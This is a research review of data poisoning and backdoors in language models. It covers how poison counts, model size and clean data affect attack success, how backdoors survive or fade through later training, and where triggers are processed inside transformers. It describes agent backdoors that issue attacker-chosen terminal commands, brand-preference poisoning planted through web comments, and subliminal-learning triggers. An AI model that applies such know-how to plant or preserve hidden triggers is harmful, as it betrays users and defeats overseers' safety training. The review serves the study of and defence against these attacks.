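In the from-scratch poisoning runs, model size and clean data grew together, while the number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor stayed about the same. This could be because the two had opposite effects that cancelled out, or because neither had an effect. Experiments that change only one of them can help distinguish these explanations. If larger models learn or retain rare associations better, a larger model trained on the same poisoned text should have a stronger backdoor. If clean text weakens these associations, adding more of it to a fixed amount of poisoned text should weaken the backdoor.

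### Larger models on the same poisoned text

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command the attacker chose. One of the two triggers was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was a family of ordinary-looking strings that can turn up in a user's own request.

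The training that turned the models into agents used no poisoned data. The models were fine-tuned on example tasks, then trained on people's preferences between answers, then trained with reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. Hu and colleagues tested each finished agent on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, with 32 attempts per prompt. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Range over seeds | Success per attempt |
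|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers. Batch size and learning rate were the same at every size, so they cannot explain the difference. Results varied a lot between seeds, though. With the rare trigger, the best of the smallest models did almost as well as the worst of the largest.

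Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works also makes models of different sizes look more alike than they are. An agent that succeeds on 0.7% of attempts would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 20% of the time. Per attempt, the largest model was roughly 70 times as likely as the smallest to issue the attacker's command after the ordinary trigger.

Bowen had already found that larger models are easier to poison during fine-tuning. The new result extends this finding to poisoning during pretraining, with the training text held constant.

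#### Better memory or greater skill

Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a low-frequency association through post-training. But the association was not rare during pretraining. Judging by the document counts in their other runs, the poisoned 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents, or roughly four per training step. Models had to remember the backdoor across a long stretch of clean text only after the poisoning stopped.

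The results after each stage of post-training provide a partial test. From the smallest model to the largest, the ordinary trigger's success rates were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% after fine-tuning on example tasks, and 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The difference between sizes was therefore already there after fine-tuning, and later stages hardly changed it.

But those later stages were short, with about 11,000 steps of fine-tuning, about 220 steps of preference training, and about 60 batches of reinforcement learning. If small models forgot the backdoor, they probably did so during fine-tuning, and there is no good baseline from before that stage. The pretrained models had not yet learned the test's chat format, so their success rates were mostly low and very erratic. Three 4-billion-parameter models that differed only in random seed scored between 1.3% and 85.0%.

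Larger models may also be better at carrying out the attack. The poison in these runs described the rule in prose, so an agent had to recognize that the rule applied to a request, then write a complete command. When the poison consisted of example conversations, the attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters. A small model might remember the description as well as a large one but still fail to act on it. Souly and colleagues' language switch largely avoids this problem.

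A test could separate the two explanations by giving each model the beginning of a sentence that describes the rule and measuring how likely the model is to complete it correctly before and after fine-tuning. If small models could complete the sentence before fine-tuning but not after, that would support the retention hypothesis. If they could still complete it but did not act on the rule, the difference between model sizes would be one of skill.

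Whichever explanation is right, the models learned more than a memorized string. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models responded 92.0% of the time to members of the trigger family that had never appeared in the poison, and 92.2% of the time to those that had. This fits the fact version of the hypothesis but also shows some of the generalization that the rule version requires.

#### Fewer poisoned documents

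Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, with one seed per setting. In the 4-billion-parameter model, lowering the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.01% of the same corpus cut success with the rare trigger from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, success was 1.4%. The last two rates are 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, and Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to noise.

In further runs, each model size had its own compute-optimal corpus, but the number of poisoned documents was the same across sizes, much as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded. With 50,000 and the rare trigger, it succeeded 0.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion.

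These figures fit neither a constant threshold nor a steady advantage for larger models, but they provide almost no evidence about the size exponent a. Much of the 20.8% must be due to chance, because it is more than twice what any of the three models of that size achieved in the main experiment, which used four times the poison rate and about ten times as many poisoned documents.

The failure with 250 documents does not contradict the from-scratch results either. The documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as the same number in the earlier runs. The behavior was also much more demanding than producing gibberish, and it had to survive post-training. The threshold count depends on the behavior and the test, so 250 documents were never likely to be enough for every attack.

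### A planted preference that larger models lose

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite about retention. The researchers mainly investigated whether comments planted on public websites would survive the crawling and filtering that produce training data. They estimate that a comment aimed at a random crawled page would reach the final dataset about 0.13% of the time. They also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor, to see how such text affects a model.

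The preference has no trigger, but comparing how well it survives across model sizes is still informative. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, with the poison at a fixed rate, then fine-tuned it on clean data to follow instructions. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each poisoned model preferred the favored company than a clean model of the same size did.

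| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | After | 0.01% poison, before tuning | After | 0.1% poison, before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

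Graf and colleagues describe the effect of poison before instruction tuning as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher poisoning rates. At 0.1% the effect was about the same at every size, but at 0.001% it nearly quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest. That increase cannot be attributed to size alone, because at a fixed rate the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

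Models that trained on similar amounts of poison make a fairer comparison. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at 0.001%. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the larger model trained on 11 times as much clean text. With ten times as much poison in both, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. So the poison count predicts the effect fairly well, as it did in the from-scratch backdoor runs. The results differed more between the models with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which shifted by 16.0 and 11.2 points after roughly 600,000 and 520,000 poisoned tokens.

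Instruction tuning then removed a larger share of the effect from larger models. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. If larger models were generally better at retaining rare pretraining material through later training, the share kept should have risen with size, especially since the larger models had also trained on more poison.

The two studies may differ because of the trigger. Clean post-training data contains almost nothing that resembles a rare trigger, so training on it should do little to change how a model responds to one. A brand preference affects how the model answers ordinary questions, which is what instruction tuning changes. A larger model might well learn more from the same instruction data and so lose more of the preference.

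The measurements are also less precise than they appear in the table. Graf and colleagues tested each preference on only 20 held-out pairs of completions and did not report runs with different seeds. After tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a larger shift than the 709-million-parameter model at all three rates, so the decline with size is not steady. The tuned models also answered in a chat format that was missing from most of their earlier training, which may explain some of the apparent loss.

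*Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Souly and colleagues cite, agrees with Hu and colleagues' evidence on triggered behavior. It found that backdoors survived later safety training better in larger models. Its researchers had trained the backdoors into the models directly, after pretraining. Together, these results make it plausible that larger models retain triggered behaviors better, but they do not support the broader claim that larger models better retain any rare material.

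### More clean data in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to vary the amount of clean data without changing model size. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The fine-tuning sets contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, with the poisoned examples placed at random. Attack success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the size of the set. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, but it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They could not determine why because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

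They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German after the trigger. At all three set sizes, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The threshold can therefore have risen by a factor of at most 1.8 while the data grew by a factor of 100, which gives

b < ln 1.8 / ln 100 ≈ 0.13

This is a tighter bound on the data exponent than the 0.31 from the timing of the backdoors in pretraining, although it relies on only one to three runs per setting. An equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuning results implies even slower growth, with the required number of poisoned examples rising roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. With natural logarithms, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise the requirement by about a quarter.

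The learning rate mattered more. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in sets of 1,000 rose from 20 to 90. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, which by itself should raise the number needed. If the rate fell with size in the from-scratch runs, a constant threshold could hide some ability of larger models to learn backdoors from fewer poisoned examples.

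It is less clear how much fine-tuning reveals about forgetting in pretraining. In the largest German set, a model took more than 1,000 steps on clean examples between poisoned examples, so the effect of each poisoned example had to last through many updates. But the questions and answers were short, and the whole set probably contained tens of millions of tokens at most. By comparison, in the compute-optimal from-scratch run with 600 million parameters and 250 poisoned documents, the model read 48 million tokens between poisoned documents.

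The composition of the clean data also limits the result. In the harmful-request sets, Souly and colleagues included one clean example for every poisoned one, showing a refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. Only the number of harmless instructions varied. Every set therefore contained direct evidence that the response depended on the trigger, and the amount of this evidence increased only with the number of poisoned examples. In the German sets, ordinary English answers served the same purpose, and even the smallest set had about ten of them for each poisoned example.

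### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Without such evidence, a model may learn no backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made a "teacher" by instructing Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular user name. The lists contained no German words. They fine-tuned the original model on these lists to see whether the German-only behavior would carry over, an effect known as subliminal learning.

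After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the uninstructed model had written for other names or for no name. The model trained on both answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never for other names. Training for the same number of steps on the poison alone still produced no German, so extra training does not explain the change. Even 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

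Adding clean data also strengthened the backdoor when the poisoned examples showed something closer to the trait. Fine-tuning on 600 archaic bird names led Qwen3-8B to adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its responses to the trigger name. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%.

The clearest example is an experiment by Clarke and colleagues on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that they had marked and labeled as 7, along with unmarked, correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of marked test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 unmarked, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of the other digits instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

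#### Why memory alone does not predict this

If a backdoor were just a rare association that strengthens with each exposure and fades during other training, adding clean data could only weaken it or have no effect. A model trained only on the poisoned documents should then have the strongest backdoor, because it gets the same number of exposures with no interference.

The digit classifier shows where this reasoning fails. The network labeled nearly all marked images of 0 to 4 as 7 with or without the clean images, so it had learned the poisoned examples in both cases. Without the clean images, it could use the digits' shapes to predict the 7. Adding them left the mark as the only feature that predicted the label, and the network then applied the association between the mark and 7 to digits that the poison had never included.

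Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. Suppose a language model can attribute the German to the task of continuing numbers, with weight t, or to the user name, with weight g. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poison only requires that t + g be close to 1. The training also favors small changes to the original model. This has the same effect as adding k examples with only the task and K examples with only the name, none of which call for German. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the best weights minimize

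n_p(1 − t − g)² + (k + q·n_c)t² + K·g²

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The test prompts contain the name but no number task, so the response depends only on g, and the solution is

g = 1 / (1 + K/n_p + K/(k + q·n_c))

Clarke and colleagues assume that k is much smaller than K. The task takes up far more of the prompt than the name, so the model needs a smaller adjustment to attribute the German to the task. For illustration, they set k to 50 and K to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, g is then 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 matching clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Each clean example shows the task without German, which pushes t towards zero, so the model attributes more of the German in the poisoned examples to the name.

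The equation also explains why clean data has to resemble the poison. Replacing all of the clean number lists with general instructions, for which q is near zero, returned the rate of German responses to 0%. Replacing half of the lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions.

It also suggests a reason for the flat results in other experiments. Once matching clean data is plentiful, the last term in the equation is close to zero and g depends only on n_p. Souly and colleagues' Llama datasets had as many matching refusals as poisons, and the added instructions resembled the poison much less, so adding them should hardly have changed attack success. In pretraining, almost every document lacks the trigger, and much of the text resembles the ordinary text at the start of a poisoned document, so contrast should be ample at every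 dataset size. If so, the threshold would depend on the poison count alone, and larger models would not need to make up for dilution. This argument extends the equation well beyond the experiments behind it, and K might vary with model size.

#### Where dilution returns

The strengthening has limits. When Qwen3-8B trained on 500 poisoned lists, its highest rates of German in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. Tripling the poisoned lists to 1,500 kept the highest rates between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean lists.

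Clarke and colleagues connect the decline to batches that contain less than one poisoned example on average. Their batch-size experiments support this. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, none of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced any German, although these runs took more steps than those with larger batches. With batches of 256, two of three runs reached 24%. Chang and colleagues similarly found that models forget facts faster when trained with small batches.

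The regression equation cannot capture this effect because it does not model how training proceeds. A full account seems to need both effects of clean data, which helps the model learn what the trigger does but also erodes the small gains from individual poisons. The backdoor still worked in the from-scratch pretraining runs, which had far less than one poison per batch, presumably because a model learns much more from a document full of gibberish than from a list of numbers with a faint trace of its author's instructions.

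The backdoor also required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones never produced German, 500 produced it in an average of 18.0% of responses at the end of training, and 1,500 in 70.0%. The models in these runs saw every list ten times, but the backdoor also formed without repetition. Models that read 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones once produced German in 84.0% of responses, while models that read a tenth of each ten times did so in 72.0% in one set of runs and 76.7% in another. For the same number of exposures, fresh examples thus worked at least as well as repeated ones, which is further evidence against the string version.

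One result contradicts the regression model. Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model with 4 billion parameters, needed clean lists to learn the backdoor from 15,000 poisoned ones, but it learned the backdoor from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. In the regression equation, poisoned data alone cannot raise g above k/(k + K), which is about 3% with the illustrative values.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the two language models almost entirely with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They did not study pretraining. The two models differ in more than size, so the experiments cannot show whether larger models need less contrast or tolerate more dilution.

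### How clean training erases a backdoor

The experiments so far mix poison and clean data. Forgetting is easier to see when the poison stops and clean training continues. Souly and colleagues did this with their Pythia models, which had learned to switch from English to German. One model, near the end of its original training, reached high attack success after five batches containing only poison. It then trained on clean text for the rest of the schedule, about 2 billion tokens, and its attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, as memory for facts did in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

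The five poisoned batches had also made the model respond to strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training removed these responses quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary text teaches a model which features are irrelevant. It also means a backdoor can become harder to notice as it weakens.

Three other Pythia models learned the backdoor from different mixtures of poison and clean text. All three had nearly perfect attack success when poisoning ended, but they lost it at different speeds. One declined faster than another at first, yet had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. A single measurement at the end of poisoning is therefore not enough to predict how well a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues do not claim to know which property of the mixture is responsible for the differences.

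Order mattered more in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced attack success to almost zero, however much poison the Llama model had seen. Twenty poisoned examples could implant a backdoor at the beginning but not at the end, where 100 were enough. With fewer clean examples beforehand, the model needed less poison at the end. So earlier clean fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn, although earlier clean pretraining did not have this effect on the Pythia models. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Attacks worked best when the poison was spread throughout fine-tuning, which starts the learning early and limits the time for forgetting.

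#### Training against the behavior

Training that directly opposes a behavior removes it much faster. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples reduced attack success to below 30%. For Pythia, 250 steps of this training brought attack success close to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

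This contrast helps explain why studies disagree about whether backdoors persist through post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training largely teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it counters the second behavior and has little to do with the first. The attack that Hu and colleagues studied also survived, in training that taught the agents to use a terminal but never penalized the attacker's command.

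Interference therefore depends on the content of the later data as well as its amount. The working formula represents clean data only by its number of tokens, D. That may be adequate for pretraining on web text, since little of it is related to the backdoor, but a few hundred well-chosen examples can interfere with the backdoor more than billions of ordinary tokens do.

The tests also do not show whether the models lost the association or only stopped acting on it. Souly and colleagues trained the models against answering in German in general, without showing them the trigger. Part of the link from trigger to German could therefore remain, which would make the backdoor easier to restore with a little more poison. Because the Pythia models were all the same size, the decay curves do not show whether a larger model loses a backdoor more slowly.

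## Where backdoors and facts are stored inside a model

Researchers cannot tell by testing a model's output whether a backdoor has been lost or suppressed. They also cannot tell this way whether a backdoor and a rarely mentioned fact depend on the same parts of the network, because two different mechanisms could learn and forget at similar speeds. If backdoors and facts do depend on the same parts, measurements made on facts should apply fairly well to backdoors, but otherwise the resemblance could be a coincidence.

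### Facts as cues and responses

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier positions, then a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward steps store cues paired with responses.

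If x is the vector at some position, the feed-forward step computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. Multiplying x by a key gives a score for how well they match. The function f turns negative scores into zero, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its score. Suppose the vector after "Orsa Velling" scores 2 against a key whose value favors "Tarnmouth", and −0.5 against a key whose value favors "Paris". The output then includes twice the first value and none of the second.

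Geva and colleagues investigated what the keys respond to by sampling 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 training passages that matched it best. The student found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows.

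The values fit the account less well. In the lower ten layers, a value's top-ranked token almost never matched the token that followed its key's best-matching passage. In the upper layers, agreement reached 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. A typical passage also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. So a fact is unlikely to be stored in a single key and value. The key-value description is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

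### Tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually makes the prediction wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved vector. If the right answer becomes likely again, that vector carried information the prediction depends on.

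Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by adding noise and then restoring parts of the model's original computation. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about a subject, and that attention in later layers carries this information to the end of the prompt.

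They tested this by editing the weight matrix W of one middle layer so that Wk = v, where k is the vector that represents the subject and v is a vector that produces a new answer. The edit changed the layer's response to other input vectors as little as possible. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence about where facts are stored. Stronger evidence is that the edits also worked under new wordings and left other subjects mostly unaffected.

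*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Edits did not work better in the layers where tracing found the fact, although they should if editing overwrites the stored fact. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, which Meng and colleagues' method edits by default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

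A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold an association, but the model may have originally stored it elsewhere. The tracing results do not depend on the edits, and Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information. But the same objection applies to any claim that a backdoor is stored in a layer because changing that layer changes the backdoor.

### What would count as shared storage

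A convincing test of whether facts and backdoors share storage would use one model that had learned rare facts and a backdoor from similar numbers of exposures. Researchers would trace both with the same method, then disable the parts that matter most for the facts. If this weakened the backdoor much more than disabling randomly chosen parts of the same layers did, the two would share storage in a meaningful sense. Finding both in feed-forward layers would not be enough to show this, since these layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. The studies described below trace backdoors without tracing facts in the same model, so they can only show whether the mechanisms look alike.

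### A toxic backdoor in the early layers

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters, on text, 3% of which was poisoned. A three-word phrase triggered toxic language. They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger, which removes the component's response to the trigger.

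The intact model had an attack success rate of 0.29, measured as the average toxicity score of its output after the trigger. Replacing a single feed-forward step in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing attention in layers 2 to 8 lowered it to no lower than 0.23, and nothing beyond layer 8 had a significant effect. Layer 1 is hard to interpret because removing either its attention or its feed-forward step made the model incoherent. In much smaller models with three layers, replacing any feed-forward step eliminated the backdoor.

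The backdoor depends on feed-forward steps, as facts seem to, but it is not confined to one of them. Attack success was still 0.12 with layers 2 and 3 both replaced.

A further experiment makes the location less certain. Lamparth and Reuel repeated the poisoned fine-tuning while keeping one feed-forward step frozen. This cut attack success to between 0.12 and 0.14, and it made little difference whether the frozen step was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. The last three are in the part of the network that had seemed irrelevant to the finished backdoor. As with facts, the place where a behavior shows up in a finished model is a poor guide to which weights one must change to affect it. (They also mention that attackers can implant backdoors with tools made for editing facts.)

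The backdoor was fairly weak and was planted by fine-tuning at a high poison rate. A backdoor planted during pretraining, when the rest of the network is still forming, might be stored somewhere else.

### A language switch planted in pretraining

The Gaperon models, a family of French-English language models, allow a closer comparison. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that both triggers worked over 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and over 98% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion.

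#### Attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether these triggers use the same attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer) as ordinary language choice. To find the heads involved in the trigger, they gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin phrase as long as the trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of a French continuation. To find the heads involved in ordinary French, they made the same kind of replacement using passages already in French.

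The ten highest-ranked heads for the trigger and the ten for ordinary language overlapped in every model and for both languages. The two lists shared between three and six heads, which is 0.18 to 0.43 of all the heads on either list. Two random lists would usually share none.

Both rankings favor heads that make French or German more likely, so they mainly identify the heads that produce the response. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32. Lasnier and colleagues also replaced whole layers' vectors at the trigger's tokens and found that information about the trigger forms much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network at all three model sizes.

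Disabling the shared heads made German text harder to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models trained on so much French that it became a default. That may be right, but the experiment still gives no direct evidence that the French trigger needs the shared heads.

#### From the trigger to the output

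Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used a version of causal tracing to follow the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They put the nine-token trigger at the end of an English prompt, disrupted its tokens, restored one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

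In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads move information from the trigger's tokens to the last position. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20 to 25%. The order of tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. With the nine tokens scrambled, only 12% of prompts favored French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. When the words were rearranged instead, four of the five orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. The detector seems to recognize each word separately and then add up the evidence.

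The signal is hard to see through most of the middle and later layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell English from French using the model's internal vectors. The classifiers recognized ordinary French at every layer but labeled triggered prompts as English until near the last layer. The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the direction that normally separates the two languages. But they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so it is safer to conclude only that the signal differs from the one ordinary French text produces.

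The feed-forward step in the last layer then accounts for about 63% of the preference for French. Attention in layer 17 is next at 22%, though its share varies widely between prompts. The late heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified do not stand out here, perhaps because the two studies disrupted the model differently and scored different outputs.

Some of the numbers depend on how the researchers disrupted the trigger. Random noise, which Meng and colleagues also used, often made the model write repeated characters or fragments of code. When Kulumba and colleagues used common English words instead, most of their results barely changed, but the share of the effect recovered at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. Exact claims about early layers therefore need some caution, for both facts and backdoors.

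#### How similar the routes are

| | Facts | Toxic backdoor | French backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 Medium | Gaperon 8B |
| Learned during | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Parts that respond to the cue | Feed-forward steps, about a third of the way through | Feed-forward steps, 8–25% of the way through | Attention heads, 10–20% of the way through |
| Parts that deliver the response | Late attention | Not identified | Mostly the last feed-forward step |

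In all three cases, the model responds to the cue well before it produces the output. But Kulumba and colleagues based their analysis on an earlier three-phase account of how models recall facts, so some of the resemblance comes from what they were looking for. The details also differ. Recalling facts relies on feed-forward steps in the middle layers, while for the French trigger no feed-forward step between layers 5 and 30 contributed positively. If the trigger is a stored fact, it does not seem to be stored where Meng and colleagues found facts about landmarks.

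This may be because a landmark has many properties, and a model has to select the one relevant to the prompt. The trigger always leads to the same response, so the model can skip the lookup. Tracing a fact about a subject with only one property, such as an invented person described only by her birthplace, would help show whether this explains the difference.

### How networks learn poisoned images

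Backdoors might also resemble facts in how a model learns them, regardless of where it stores them. The most detailed records of backdoor learning come from image classifiers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked poisoned and clean examples while a network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. Each poisoned photograph had the attacker's chosen label and a trigger, such as a faint pattern blended over the whole picture.

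In most settings, the network's loss fell faster on poisoned photographs than on clean ones, and faster still when the trigger was stronger or the poison rate higher. Wu and colleagues explain that linking one pattern to one class is simpler than learning what a cat or a truck looks like. The exception was an attack that puts a small patch on the picture, which the network learned more slowly, probably because random changes to the images during training often spoiled the patch.

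They also found that poisoned examples had larger gradients than clean ones at every poison rate and trigger strength, and that these gradients agreed more with one another. To measure agreement, they divided the squared average of a parameter's gradient by its variance across examples. If two examples push a parameter by 3 and 5, the average is 4 and the variance is 1, so the ratio is 16. If they push it by −3 and 5, the ratio is about 0.06. High agreement means that each poisoned example adds to the effect of the last. The fact version of the hypothesis needs this accumulation, but these measurements don't show how much ordinary data undoes it. Huang and colleagues used gradient overlaps to try to measure that.

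Forgetting complicates the comparison with pretraining. Wu and colleagues counted an example as forgotten if the network classified it correctly after one pass through the data and wrongly after the next. The network forgot poisoned examples less often than clean ones only when both the poison rate and the trigger strength were high enough. At low rates, each poisoned example still produced a large gradient, but there were too few poisoned examples to dominate the updates.

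The "low" poison rate is 0.1%, about 29 times the rate in the smallest of the from-scratch language models with 250 poisoned documents and about 600 times the rate in the largest. The classifier also sees the same poisoned images again on every pass through its training data. These results make it plausible that a language model learns a lot from a single poisoned document, but they give no reason to expect it to retain what it learned through a billion tokens of other text.

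### A new detector for an old behavior

The cue-and-response account can by itself explain how a model stores a fact like Velling's birthplace, because the response is one short name. For a switch to German, the model can only store a cue to use the German it already knows, because no stored value could contain hundreds of tokens that vary with the prompt.

The Gaperon results suggest that the backdoor may have two parts. Early in the network, the model detects a rare string, which it must have learned to do from the poisoned documents because nothing else in the data would require it. Near the output, the trigger uses at least some of the components that produce ordinary French. The detector may only have to switch the first few tokens to the new language. Both Gaperon studies measured the effect at the start of the continuation, so they do not show how much the trigger matters after that.

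On this account, the memory explanation applies mainly to the detector, which has to form from a few exposures and survive long stretches of clean text, much like a rare fact. Clean text in the target language keeps training the behavior, so the behavior is not at the same risk of being forgotten. This would help explain why dilution hinders an attacker so little, but only for backdoors that trigger something the model can already do. Hu and colleagues' attack, which failed with 250 documents, also required the model to learn the response.

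It is less clear how much of the behavior must exist before the backdoor is implanted. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger reliably and attribute this to the model's limited German, which they estimate at less than 1% of its training data. They think this suggests that such triggers depend on existing competence in the language. But the German trigger worked over 98% of the time in the same model, so even a small share of German was apparently enough for the switch itself. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way or need their own.

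Souly and colleagues imitated safety training without ever showing the models the trigger. If the detector and the behavior are separate, this training should have changed the behavior and left the detector mostly intact. Tracing the trigger before and after the training would test this. Repeating the measurement during ordinary clean training, in models of several sizes, would show whether larger models keep the detector longer. The Gaperon studies found triggers forming at similar depths in models of three sizes, but they examined finished models and did not measure how long the detector lasts.

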